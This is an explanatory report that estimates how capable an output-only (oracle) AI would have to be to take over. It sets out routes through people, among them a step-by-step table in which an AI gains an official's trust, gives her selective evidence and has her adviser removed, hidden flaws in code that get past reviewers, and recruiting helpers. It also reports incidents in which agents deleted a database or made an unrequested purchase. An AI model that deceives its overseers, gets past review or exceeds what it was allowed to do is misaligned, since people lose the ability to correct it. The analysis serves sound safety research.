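# Estimating how capable an output-only AI would need to be to take over

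## What is an output-only AI, and what is its takeover threshold?

An output-only AI can affect the world only through the answers it gives. It may write text, code or the design of a machine, but it cannot run the code, build the machine or send anyone a message. A person or another system has to act on its answers. An agent, by contrast, can act directly, for example by running code, sending messages or spending money. Much of the older literature calls an output-only AI an oracle, and some writers call it a tool AI.

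Interest in output-only AI grew out of a worry about takeover, which means an AI gaining lasting control over humanity's future against people's wishes. If a very capable AI might attempt this, one precaution is to let it do nothing except answer questions. That should make takeover harder, but how much harder is an open question. Researchers approach it by estimating the takeover threshold, which is how capable an output-only AI would have to be before takeover became a realistic prospect.

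### Oracles and tools

The usual definition comes from *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), which describes an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The paper considers a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, whose builders might have got its motives wrong. Confining it to answering questions would limit how it could act on those motives. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

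In the same year, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar-looking proposal, but as part of a criticism of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The passage circulated as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His model was Google Maps. He imagined two programs that both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool prints a summary for its user of what A is, what would probably follow from it, and which other actions also score well. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate the calculating from the executing, and so could choose to build the tool.

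He did not regard a tool as a kind of oracle. As he read the literature, an oracle has a goal of its own and people confine it by force. A tool has no goals, so it might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but it has no reason to deceive anyone. Other writers define the terms differently. Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, a post he has since marked as not reflecting his current thinking, used "tool AI" for an oracle that does not improve itself. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses "oracle" more broadly, to cover both tools without goals and rational agents whose only output is their answers. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classifies oracles as a type of "genie", an AI that pursues a series of limited goals set by a user.

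These writers disagree about what goes on inside the system. "Output-only" describes only the channel, so it covers all of their cases. The disagreement still matters for risk because a box affects whether a takeover attempt could succeed, while Karnofsky's argument is about whether an AI would make one.

In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong doubted that a lack of goals would even rule out takeover attempts. He pointed to the step in which the tool summarises its plan, where someone has to specify what makes a summary good. If the criterion is that people will later agree it was good, a plan that ends by rewiring human minds to agree scores very well, and the program may list it under the heading "cure all humans". A comment on the essay argues that if P depends on how the operators will respond to seeing a plan, the program selects its answers partly for their effect on readers, and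 misleading answers can win. Scoring only what would happen once people carried the plan out removes that pressure, but makes P harder to specify.

### How an answer becomes an action

A driver asks her phone for the quickest way to the airport. The navigation program displays a route, but it crosses a bridge she knows is closed, so she asks for another and takes that one. The program affected the trip only through a person who read its answers, judged them and turned the steering wheel.

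If the same calculation runs in a driverless car, nobody reads or judges the directions before the car follows them, although the route-finding software may be unchanged. An output-only AI that writes code can become part of an agent even more easily. A programmer asks an AI for a script to tidy a folder, reads the script and runs it. After a month of good scripts, she stops reading them. Then she writes a short program that runs each script on arrival, sends any error messages back to the AI as the next question, and repeats until the folder is tidy. The AI still produces only text, but the whole system acts, observes the result and acts again with nobody judging the steps, so it is an agent for the purposes of this report.

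Karnofsky foresaw a mild version of this, in which programmers let a tool skip particular human reviews of its data collection once experience had shown that the process worked. One commenter on his text imagined the extreme version, in which a person is still in the loop but only presses a key. The program calculates the best plan for peace on earth and reports it with the words "press Enter for achieving peace".

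Byrnes hoped for a rule that outside auditors could check, under which an AI with general intelligence could do nothing but put pixels on a screen. When a reader asked whether a voice assistant that could also telephone a hospital on request would break the rule, he answered that it would be an agent. The rule limits what the AI can output but not who or what reads the screen, so the reader could be another program instead of a person. There is also a commercial incentive to remove the human. Byrnes summarised the argument of Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* as economic, because an AI that can act gets more done, and faster, than one whose every suggestion waits for a human.

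Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offer a vocabulary that helps to sort these cases. They separate three things about a system's surroundings:

- The deployment context is the use to which people put the system together with the setting in which they use it. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army and an AI that helps the same army select targets share a setting and differ greatly in risk.
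- Affordances are the means of affecting the world that the system has, such as internet access or a bank account.
- Permissions are the authorisations that govern what it may do with its affordances. An AI may have access to a social media site and permission only to read it.

An output-only AI has a single affordance, which is to present answers. Its deployment context can still be anything from a classroom to a war ministry. The tidy-folder program changed the affordances without any change to the AI itself, and a user who stops reading scripts has in effect given the AI more permissions. Stix and colleagues warn that a future AI might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more affordances and permissions, so a sufficiently persuasive answer could remove the output-only restriction.

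### A formal definition of the threshold

For a chosen probability p, the takeover threshold is the smallest capability c for which

P(takeover | c, deployment, defences, the AI tries) ≥ p.

The vertical bar means "given". The threshold has a value only once everything to the right of the bar is fixed, so two estimates that fix these things differently do not contradict each other. The same is true of p, because an AI may need much less capability for a one per cent chance of takeover than for an even chance.

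*Deployment* covers who asks the AI questions, how many people do so and for how long, what they ask about, and what happens to the answers. The same model would have very different opportunities with one careful user for an afternoon than with a hundred million users over several years.

*Defences* are anything that could stop a harmful answer from having its effect. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong's companion to the 2012 oracle paper, describes several. The operators can reset the AI after each run, which blocks some long-term plans. They can check a random sample of its answers, drawing the sample only after it has answered so that it cannot tell which questions are tests. They can also put the same question to several differently built oracles that have no contact with each other, so that a lie succeeds only if they all happen to tell the same one. Each measure,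 if it works, raises the threshold.

*The AI tries* means that the system selects its answers to bring about a takeover, as far as its skill allows. The condition separates capability from propensity. Stix and colleagues define capabilities as what a system can do under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and ample resources, and propensities as what it tends to do in ordinary use. Leaving aside control that an AI might gain without aiming at it, the overall risk is the product of two factors:

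P(takeover) = P(the AI tries) × P(takeover | the AI tries).

The threshold concerns only the right-hand factor. Karnofsky's tool, if it worked as he described, would have a propensity close to zero, but it would still have a threshold, because we can ask how capable it would need to be to succeed if it tried to take over. So a model's good behaviour in everyday use is no evidence that it is below the threshold.

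The remaining symbol, c, is a profile, meaning a list of levels, one for each skill that a takeover might draw on, such as persuasion or planning. One profile is smaller than another only if it is lower in at least one skill and higher in none. An AI with superb persuasion and modest technical knowledge therefore can't be ranked against one with the opposite strengths, and either might reach p by a different route. This means there can be many smallest profiles, which together form a boundary through the space of possible skills. Reducing that boundary to a single number requires an assumption about how the skills rise together, for instance by following one company's successive models.

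Nobody has drawn that boundary. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities loss of control would require, which sub-skills make them up, or at what levels they become dangerous. They also found no agreed way to handle combinations, where moderate levels of two skills might suffice together although neither would alone. AI companies' own thresholds did not resolve these questions. When Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic had set one of its thresholds at the ability to automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and Google DeepMind had set one by how far a model had sped up AI development. Both thresholds measure research ability, and estimating the probability of takeover from them requires several further assumptions.

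### Which outcome counts

The formula also needs a precise definition of "takeover", because a lesser outcome has a lower threshold. If a broader category of disaster includes every event in a narrower one, the broader category is at least as probable at every level of skill, so its threshold is no higher.

Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of losing control of an AI. *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but that people can stop with little effort. Their examples are a coding system that wiped a company's live database against explicit instructions, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. *Bounded* loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, though perhaps only with great effort. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction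 as the leading case. Stix and colleagues put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they took from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation.

Deviation, bounded disaster and takeover require very different levels of capability from an output-only AI. Deviation requires almost no skill, since a confident wrong answer about a database command is enough if a user runs the command. A bounded disaster requires an answer that gets past whatever checks protect something important. Takeover requires effects that last while people try to undo them, which suggests that the AI must foresee and defeat their countermeasures using only further answers.

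Takeover differs from strict loss of control, however. An AI that ruled permanently over a living humanity would have taken over, yet Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because they considered it too uncertain. A malfunction that killed everyone would be strict loss of control even if no AI had gained control of anything. Their evidence is also weakest on persistence, the difficulty of halting the harm, which matters most for takeover. From 130 works they extracted 40 scenarios of lost control, of which only 12 (eight bounded and four strict) were concrete enough for an economic estimate. They used that same estimate for both a scenario's severity and its persistence, so their chart cannot show how much more capability an AI would need to make a given amount of damage permanent.

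### How far does removing direct action raise the threshold?

Every method of estimation has to address how far the takeover threshold moves when an AI loses its direct affordances and everything else stays the same. The threshold should be at least as high for an output-only AI, since an agent can also give answers and so has every route to takeover that an output-only AI has. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* accordingly calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs. In practice, other things may change too, since people might well trust a boxed system more and check it less. According to the summary of Bostrom's chapter, the safety ranking of oracles, genies and more independent AIs is less obvious than it looks.

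One view is that restricting an AI to output barely changes the takeover threshold, because the AI can induce people to take the actions it can't. Armstrong's companion paper compares the oracle to a committee of extremely clever and convincing people who think very fast and never quarrel. Such a committee could promise an end to poverty or disease, exploit rivalries among its keepers, or hand over a brilliant invention with a hidden flaw. It might not need to trick anyone if the economy came to depend on it so heavily that nobody dared to switch it off. Because the argument assumes a superintelligence, it supports the claim that a threshold exists but gives little help in locating it.

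The opposite position is that a narrow enough channel would stop even a very intelligent AI. The same paper gives the best arguments for it. An AI might pick a sophisticated electronic lock by blinking a light at it, but it cannot kick down a wall without limbs. If the operators accept only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. Sending out a program of 3,000 characters, at eight bits a character, would take about 15,000 such answers. For some channels, there might be no sufficient capability profile, and therefore no threshold. But bandwidth limits how much an AI can transmit, and a single false "yes" to the question of whether a new virus is harmless could matter more than any program. Armstrong grants that an oracle confined to three answers could still steer people through the content of those answers. The calculation also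 doesn't apply when people ask an AI for essays and software, which are most of what makes it useful.

*Tools versus agents* makes an argument that falls between these positions. Suppose a plan consists of killing people one at a time. An agent could start on it directly, but an output-only AI would gain nothing by proposing it, because even if the wording hid the purpose, the people carrying out the plan would grow suspicious after the second death and stop. The AI needs plans that people will start willingly and won't want to abandon until it is too late, and finding those takes more skill than finding plans that merely work. Armstrong nevertheless judged a tool only slightly safer than a free agent. Any plan can use the AI itself as a resource, so the highest-scoring plans will tend to include building an agent or releasing the tool from its restrictions. Once the AI talks someone into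 that step, it no longer needs everyone else's cooperation, and the lower threshold for an agent applies.

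## Which skills would a takeover through output alone require?

Researchers can't directly test how capable an AI would have to be to take over, so they break the question into parts. They list the routes by which an AI could take over, divide each route into steps, and name the skill each step needs. This procedure, called decomposition, produces questions about particular skills, some of which researchers can test.

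In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use a version of decomposition in which they also look for whatever might block each step. In their illustrative chain, a hazard involving AI has effects that reach the real world and spread, attempts to intervene fail, and the result is a catastrophe from which humanity does not recover. They stress that every link needs a separate argument. An experiment in which an AI changes volunteers' minds is evidence about one link, but it doesn't show whether people could undo whatever they did as a result.

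To take over, an AI must complete every step of at least one route. Suppose, with invented scores out of ten, that a persuasion route requires 7 for persuasion and 5 for planning, while a design route requires 9 for technical design and 3 for planning. An AI that scores 8 for persuasion, 6 for planning and 2 for technical design would fail at the design route but could still take over through persuasion. If several steps of a route use the same skill, the AI needs enough of that skill for the hardest step.

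Few complete breakdowns of a takeover into steps exist. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points to a shortage of step-by-step accounts of how AI could go from its present abilities to causing a catastrophe. The literature does contain lists of dangerous skills, but usually without the steps that would show what each skill is for.

### Three published lists

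Nick Bostrom named six "cognitive superpowers" in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, he counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation.

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) gave a non-exhaustive list of seven capabilities relevant to loss of control. Later that year, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the evidence for eight properties they had taken from published threat models, which are accounts of how a particular harm could happen.

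| What the entry concerns | Bostrom's superpowers | Bengio and colleagues | Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and pursuing goals | Strategizing | Agentic capabilities | Agency |
| Influencing people | Social manipulation | Persuasion; theory of mind | Persuasion |
| Creating false beliefs | – | Deception | Strategic deception |
| Knowing its own situation | – | Situational awareness | Situational awareness |
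| Getting past monitoring | – | Oversight evasion | – |
| Copying itself | – | Autonomous replication and adaptation | Autonomous replication |
| Improving itself | Intelligence amplification | – | – |
| Breaking into computers | Hacking | – | – |
| Inventing technology | Technology research | – | – |
| Making money | Economic productivity | – | – |
| Tendencies more than skills | – | – | Goal misgeneralization; reward hacking; self-preservation |

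Only planning and influence over people appear in all three lists. The two recent lists resemble each other but share little else with Bostrom's, mainly because they concern a different stage of events. Bostrom asked what an AI would need to overpower a civilisation. His scenario ends with the AI carrying out its plan openly, perhaps after killing the humans who might oppose it, so he included the means of acquiring money, weapons and infrastructure. The recent lists are about escaping control. Uuk and colleagues count control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which could happen while the AI is still far from controlling anything else.

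Bostrom's list has no separate entry for deception or for knowing when a question is a test, although the AI in his scenario pretends to be nice while it prepares. Some gaps in the table look more deliberate than they are. Bengio and colleagues leave hacking out of their seven capabilities, but the accompanying text mentions offensive ability as a way for an AI to stop people regaining control. Stix and colleagues found that an earlier edition of Bengio and colleagues' report named both offensive cyber skills and general research ability.

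The entries in the last row do not belong in an estimate of the takeover threshold. Goal misgeneralization means that a model has learned an unintended goal that happened to produce good results in training. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how training scores a model's behaviour, and self-preservation means resisting shutdown. These bear mostly on whether an AI would attempt a takeover, and the threshold takes the attempt as given. Uuk and colleagues meant to focus on capabilities, but they acknowledge that capabilities and propensities are sometimes hard to separate.

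### What people could supply

The lists describe an AI that can act for itself. Uuk and colleagues found agency in every threat model they drew on, to the point that they often write "agent" for the AI. Adapting the lists to an output-only AI means asking, for each skill, whether a takeover could still succeed if the AI had none of it. People can fill the gap if they would do the work willingly, either because they share the AI's aim or because they don't see where the work leads. The skills then fall into three groups:

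- **The AI must have it.** This group contains planning, persuasion, deception, situational awareness and theory of mind, which is the ability to infer what people believe and want. Oversight evasion belongs here in a reduced form. An output-only AI can't disable a monitor, but its answers have to get past whoever checks them.
- **People could supply it.** They could carry out plans, make money, run programs that break into computers, do laboratory work and build better AI systems.
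- **The AI can do without it.** Autonomous replication is the main example, along with the three tendencies in the last row of the table.

Agency covers both making a plan and executing it, so it had to be split to fit this scheme. Users can execute a plan for the AI, but planning is harder to hand over. A power-hungry person with good strategic sense might use an AI that had none, but any takeover would then be by that person, not the AI.

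Situational awareness also differs for a system that sees only questions. An agent can see the results of its actions and adjust. An output-only AI has to infer from the next question, if there is one, who read its last answer and what they did about it. If its operators reset it after each run, it may learn nothing. It needs fewer skills than an agent but may need some of them at a higher level, because it has to plan with so little feedback.

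The hacking skills an output-only AI needs depend on its route to takeover. It might find a weakness in a computer system and write a program to exploit it, but somebody else has to run the program, and anyone who does so knowingly is an accomplice. If people already use the AI to write their software, it may not need to break in, because they let its code into their systems. It must then be able to write a flaw that reviewers miss, since users who don't know about the plan can't do this for it.

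Self-replication matters to an agent because copies on other machines would survive if its developer switched off the original. An output-only AI can't copy itself anywhere, but its developer may run many copies to serve customers. Stix and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether, even for agents, self-replication is strictly necessary for the risks they associate with autonomous replication. The skill would become relevant again if people gave the AI direct access, since it would then face the same problem of surviving a shutdown as an agent does.

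An AI without a bank account can't earn money, but a business that follows its advice can, and the business owns the profits. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* imagined an AI that traded shares well enough to gather trillions of dollars, and thought that this would give significant power to its "masters". Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before it tolerated such dominance. An output-only AI needs influence over how other people spend their money, which it could have without helping them earn it.

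Self-improvement is a similar case. In Bostrom's scenario, an AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement and may develop whatever superpowers it lacks. An output-only AI can only offer its developers ideas and code for a successor. The developers decide how to train that successor, which might be more capable without sharing the AI's aims. In *Superintelligence 8*, a commenter suggested that an AI with extreme skill at social manipulation could get human researchers to do the work, and that an AI with plenty of money could do so with only ordinary social skills. If skills can replace each other like this, weakness in one is poor evidence that an AI is below the threshold for takeover.

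### Four routes through people

The simplest route is for people to give the AI more access. It might persuade its operators to do this, or it might only have to be useful enough that restricting it looks expensive. Bengio and colleagues note that companies come under pressure to relax costly limits on access and permissions. Since more access would not by itself give the AI control, this route requires at least the skills an agent would need to take over, plus whatever it took to get the access.

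The AI might also recruit people who help it knowingly. Bengio and colleagues mention that someone might direct an AI to undermine human control out of malice, or because they think less human control would be good. Others who have grown attached to a system might want to free it on ethical grounds. They cite an OpenAI report that found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week. If the same rate held for the 700 million or more people they say use leading AI systems each week, that would be roughly a million people, though being attached to a chatbot is very different from joining a conspiracy on its behalf. The AI would have to judge from conversation alone who would help and who would report it, and then coordinate its helpers, who could supply physical labour, money and sometimes expertise.

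The AI might also hide a flaw in code or a design that a user requested, and the flaw might get through review because people don't check the work adequately. The AI would need enough technical skill to mislead the reviewers and enough knowledge of the surrounding system to predict what the flaw would do. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them, could keep people from looking closely. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI assistance. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. This is evidence that people can fail to check AI output in a routine task with little at stake, but not that a flaw could get through the review of critical software or that the damage would leave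 the AI in lasting control.

The remaining route is for the AI to become a trusted adviser to people who already hold power. This route suits an output-only AI best, because its purpose is to give advice and it never has to escape confinement.

### The adviser route, step by step

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post about AI in government, describes a scenario in which a busy politician's AI tries to convince her that her longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. She learned to listen to the AI after she dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill and the state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI spent hours helping her recover from that mistake. Over a month, the AI accuses the adviser, her chief of staff remarks that he has hardly been at work, and a think-tank report shows that his foreign-policy advice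 has been poor. When she asks the AI for the case in his favour, it gives her the weakest arguments available.

In this story, the politician also receives a flood of emails from constituents, some synthetic and all amplified by algorithms, which an output-only AI could not send or amplify by itself. Such an AI could influence the think-tank report if the think tank's staff asked the same AI for help. The table below covers what an AI could do through answers alone and adds a last step that is not in the story.

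| Step | Skill the AI needs | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Its advice repeatedly turns out to be right | Expertise and forecasting across many subjects | To keep asking, and to regret ignoring it |
| It summarises what the politician has no time to read | Knowing which omissions she would notice | To stop reading the originals |
| Her staff and outside experts consult it too | Keeping its answers consistent across separate conversations | To treat their agreement as independent confirmation |
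| It presents selective evidence against the adviser | Deception and theory of mind | To ask the AI, and not the adviser, for the other side |
| It recommends removing him | Persuasion and a sense of timing | To dismiss him |
| It repeats this with other officials until nobody can overrule it | Long-range planning against opponents who adapt | To give its advice binding force, and never withdraw it |

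The early steps require very few abilities that customers don't already want from an AI. An honest AI would go through the same steps, so watching for them would not reveal a takeover attempt. Governments have also begun to take these steps. The post cites US defence secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 announcement that the AI model Grok would join Google's generative AI on the Pentagon's network.

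"Persuasion" may also be the wrong name for the skill that matters most here. The post contrasts this route with a salesman's pitch. The politician believes the AI because she has done well by believing it before, and the false claim reaches her in the same form as hundreds of true ones. An AI with no gift for rhetoric could get that far by being right often enough. But the post suggests that, while such an AI could convince most people of something slightly crazy, such as an old colleague's disloyalty, it probably couldn't convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

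People could break the chain at several points. The victim of a lie can speak up, and officials have reasons not to believe convenient accusations. The post is pessimistic about both, citing tobacco executives who kept claiming that smoking was safe. It is more hopeful that rival AI systems might expose each other's lies, although they would need a motive and an opportunity. Even if the rivals disagreed in front of the politician, she might dismiss it as the sort of mistake that AIs make. Preventing copies of one AI from sharing a memory across government would undermine the consistency between conversations that makes a single source look like several (the third row of the table).

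The final row is the weakest part of the route. Governments have always had untrustworthy advisers and have mostly survived them. The comparison is imperfect because an AI would serve many officials at once and control much of what they read, but dismissing one official is still very far from permanent control over humanity. Elections, courts and rival countries would give people chances to reverse course. The post also assumes an AI that outperforms people at every remote job and speeds up AI research a hundredfold. That assumption makes the early steps easy to believe, but it does not show how much less capability would be enough.

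### Mistakes that decomposition can introduce

The adviser route alone requires skills that the three published lists lack. None of them includes the broad, dependable expertise that makes people rely on an adviser, or consistency across conversations, which an AI with a single continuous memory would have automatically. The recent lists include autonomous replication, which the adviser route does not use.

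The lists also leave out passive loss of control, in which people come to depend on AI for important decisions until they can no longer effectively oversee it. Both Bengio and colleagues and Uuk and colleagues exclude it, and Bengio and colleagues deal instead with active loss of control, in which an AI works against human oversight. Excluding passive loss of control is reasonable in a study of agents, but a power-seeking adviser would get most of its power from this kind of dependence.

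Errors in a list of required skills can make the threshold look too high or too low. Because an AI needs only one route, overlooking an easy one makes the threshold look too high. Kaj Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, emphasises how many alternative routes there may be, and argues that crucial capabilities could emerge well before superintelligence. Including an unnecessary skill, such as replication, has the same effect, since evaluators may be reassured when a model fails at something it would never have to do. Leaving out a necessary skill makes the threshold look too low. Uuk and colleagues treat their properties as necessary contributors to loss of control, but not as a set known to be sufficient, and they know of no validated model of how the properties combine.

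Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed Bostrom's book, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison. An elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice. If Davis is right, an AI could have every skill on any list of takeover skills and still lack power. Analysts who break a takeover into steps can account for this objection only if they examine the human decision at each step as closely as the skill.

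In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that experts do not agree on what combination of capabilities loss of control would require, or at what level. They name the lack of detailed threat modelling as a key gap in the evidence. The similar finding by Stix and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is not independent evidence, because Charlotte Stix was in the report's writing group and her own study cites an earlier edition to support the claim. But the definitions that Stix and colleagues collected do show the disagreement. Some researchers tie loss of control to an AI that is more intelligent than humans and others to a full superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

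## How do estimates for separate skills become one threshold?

An analyst breaks a takeover into steps and estimates the probability that an AI with a given level of skill would succeed at each one. The analyst combines those probabilities into an overall chance of takeover, then looks for the capability at which that chance reaches p, the probability that defines the threshold.

### Combining steps and combining attempts

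On a single route every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply:

P(route) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

Every factor after the first is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Suppose an AI has a 50 per cent chance of getting a politician to rely on it and, if she does, a 40 per cent chance of persuading her to dismiss her adviser. The chance of both is 20 per cent. Its chance of persuading a politician who has never relied on it would be much lower, and would be the wrong number to use.

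*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies this rule to people who attempt biological attacks with an AI's help. It multiplies the number of attacks per year by the chance that an attack passes every stage and by the expected casualties. Because the chance of passing every stage is itself a product of the chances for each stage, even a very large improvement in planning may hardly change the result while the physical stages remain very likely to fail. The paper adds that automated laboratories and DNA synthesis could turn some of these physical obstacles into information problems, which AI can help with more easily.

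Routes and attempts combine differently from steps, because only one of them has to succeed. If they are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance of at least one success is one minus the chance that all of them fail:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), or 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) for short.

If each attempt has a one per cent chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

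### How strength in one skill offsets weakness in another

Under the previous section's invented scores, an AI either had enough of a skill for a step or did not. If we use probabilities instead, a shortfall in one skill lowers the chance of success without ruling it out, and another skill can compensate.

If a route has two steps, one needing persuasion and the other technical design, and p is set at 10 per cent, then an AI that succeeds at each step 32 per cent of the time is on the threshold. So is one that succeeds at persuasion 50 per cent of the time and at design 20 per cent, or at persuasion 90 per cent and at design 11 per cent. Plotted with one skill on each axis, these profiles form a curve, which is the threshold. An AI with less than a 10 per cent chance at either step falls short of it, however good it is at the other. Adding a second route allows more profiles to reach 10 per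 cent, which moves the curve inwards.

### A worked example

The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured how difficult these steps are. To keep the threshold to a single number, the example gives the AI the same level of every skill, c, and gives every step the same difficulty, d. The chance of succeeding at a step is

P(step) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − d)).

When c equals d, the AI succeeds half the time. Each further unit of capability multiplies its odds of success by about 2.7. Sienicki and Sienicki use the same S-shaped curve for a schematic risk score, with extra terms for interactions between factors. They warn that they have not calibrated the form of the equation or its coefficients, and those used here are uncalibrated too.

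Suppose an agent needs four steps to take over. An output-only AI needs six, because it must also convince a person, and that person must then carry out the plan. The threshold is a 10 per cent chance of overall success.

For a 10 per cent chance of success in one attempt, the agent needs a 56 per cent chance at each of its four steps (0.56⁴ ≈ 0.1), which corresponds to c − d ≈ 0.25. The output-only AI needs a 68 per cent chance at each of its six steps (0.68⁶ ≈ 0.1), or c − d ≈ 0.76. With 100 independent attempts, each attempt needs only about a 0.1 per cent chance of success, so the agent needs 18 per cent per step and the output-only AI needs 32 per cent.

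| Independent attempts | Agent's threshold (c − d) | Output-only AI's threshold (c − d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 10 | −0.75 | −0.13 |
| 100 | −1.52 | −0.76 |

Removing an AI's ability to act directly raises the threshold by 0.5 to 0.8 units, while allowing it 100 independent attempts instead of one lowers the threshold by 1.5 to 1.8. The assumed number of attempts therefore matters more than whether the AI is an agent. At the capability where an agent has a 10 per cent chance of success with one attempt, an output-only AI has about a 3 per cent chance per attempt, so four attempts give it a 12 per cent chance and cancel the benefit of the restriction.

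The threshold depends on the number of attempts, which depends mostly on the deployment, so it is hard to quote a threshold for a particular model. People who notice a failed attempt may also prevent further ones. If the output-only AI could keep trying indefinitely, but each failure had a 10 per cent chance of being discovered by its operators, who would then switch it off permanently, its threshold would be about −0.11. That is almost the same as with ten attempts.

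### When attempts fail together

Attempts by one AI are unlikely to be independent. Copies of a model share its blind spots, and a defence that stops one plan may stop all the others. If 100 attempts always succeed or fail together, they count as one attempt, and the output-only AI's threshold goes back up to 0.76. If they come in ten independent batches of ten, and the attempts in each batch succeed or fail together, they count as ten.

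Attempts may also have just one step in common. Suppose all 100 plans require convincing the same official, who is open either to all of them or to none. If convincing her is no harder than any other step, the threshold rises only from −0.76 to −0.73. But the chance of takeover can't exceed the chance that she is open to persuasion, so if convincing her is two units harder than the other steps, the threshold can't fall below −0.20 even with unlimited attempts. A hard-to-beat defence that every plan must get past can therefore protect better than many defences that each stop one plan.

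The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the two human steps are exactly as difficult as the four technical ones. The next table keeps the technical steps at difficulty d and changes the difficulty of the human steps, with all attempts independent again.

| Difficulty of the two human steps | Threshold with 1 attempt | Threshold with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units easier | 0.36 | −1.27 |
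| Same as the other steps | 0.76 | −0.76 |
| 2 units harder | 1.74 | 0.05 |
| 4 units harder | 3.33 | 1.17 |

If people are easy to convince and reliable at carrying out plans, an output-only AI needs barely more capability than an agent. If each human step is two units harder than the other steps, restricting the AI to output raises the threshold by about 1.5 units, nearly as much as 100 attempts lower it. At four units harder, the restriction has the larger effect. So 100 attempts matter more than the restriction only if the human steps are not much harder than the rest, and finding out whether they are would take evidence about people.

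### Fault trees and disjunctive scenarios

Real takeover scenarios mix the two rules, since a route may contain a step that the AI can accomplish in several ways. Engineers handle such mixtures with a fault tree, which starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen, and an OR gate joins alternatives. An event tree starts from an initial event and works forward through the successes and failures that might follow. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces both methods to the nuclear and aerospace industries. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to apply them on a large scale to catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

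*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for a catastrophe in which a superintelligence seizes control from humanity. Near the top, an AND gate joins six conditions, all of which must hold. Three concern whether an AI could gain control: superintelligence is achievable through self-improvement, someone builds an AI that can start the process, and containment fails. The other three concern the AI's goals: people fail to make them safe, the AI doesn't make them safe by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on them. An estimate of the takeover threshold assumes that the AI attempts a takeover, so it needs only the first three. The model treats an oracle as one kind of confinement, which affects the chance that a superintelligence escapes. It has no effect on a separate branch, in which the developers use no containment.

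Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They also marked some gates "AND/OR?" for measures meant to make an AI's goals safe, because they didn't know whether one failure would be enough or whether several would have to coincide. Their description of containment is inconsistent on the same point. In one sentence, containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail or the superintelligence escapes, but in the next, it fails only if both happen. If two independent failures each have a 30 per cent chance, the combined probability is 9 per cent with an AND gate and 51 per cent with an OR gate.

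Barrett and Baum concentrated on self-improving AI, but Sotala (2018) wanted to avoid relying on any single story. He used a disjunctive argument, which has the form "A or B or C could happen", where any one of them would be bad enough. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, he listed alternatives under several headings, such as where an AI's dangerous capability comes from, how it gains autonomy and how many AIs there are, and built scenarios by picking from each list. In the scenario that uses the autonomy option "confined but effectively in control", Google follows the recommendations of an AI strategy adviser and grows too powerful for society to stop. The adviser also writes hard-to-understand code that quietly sabotages rival AI projects.

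According to Sotala, the number of takeover attempts depends partly on what the AIs expect of each other. In a scenario he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many systems try to take over even though they know they will probably fail, because a stronger rival might otherwise act first. That would produce many attempts at a low level of capability. However, the AIs in this scenario have already escaped, and an output-only AI would still have to arrange its escape.

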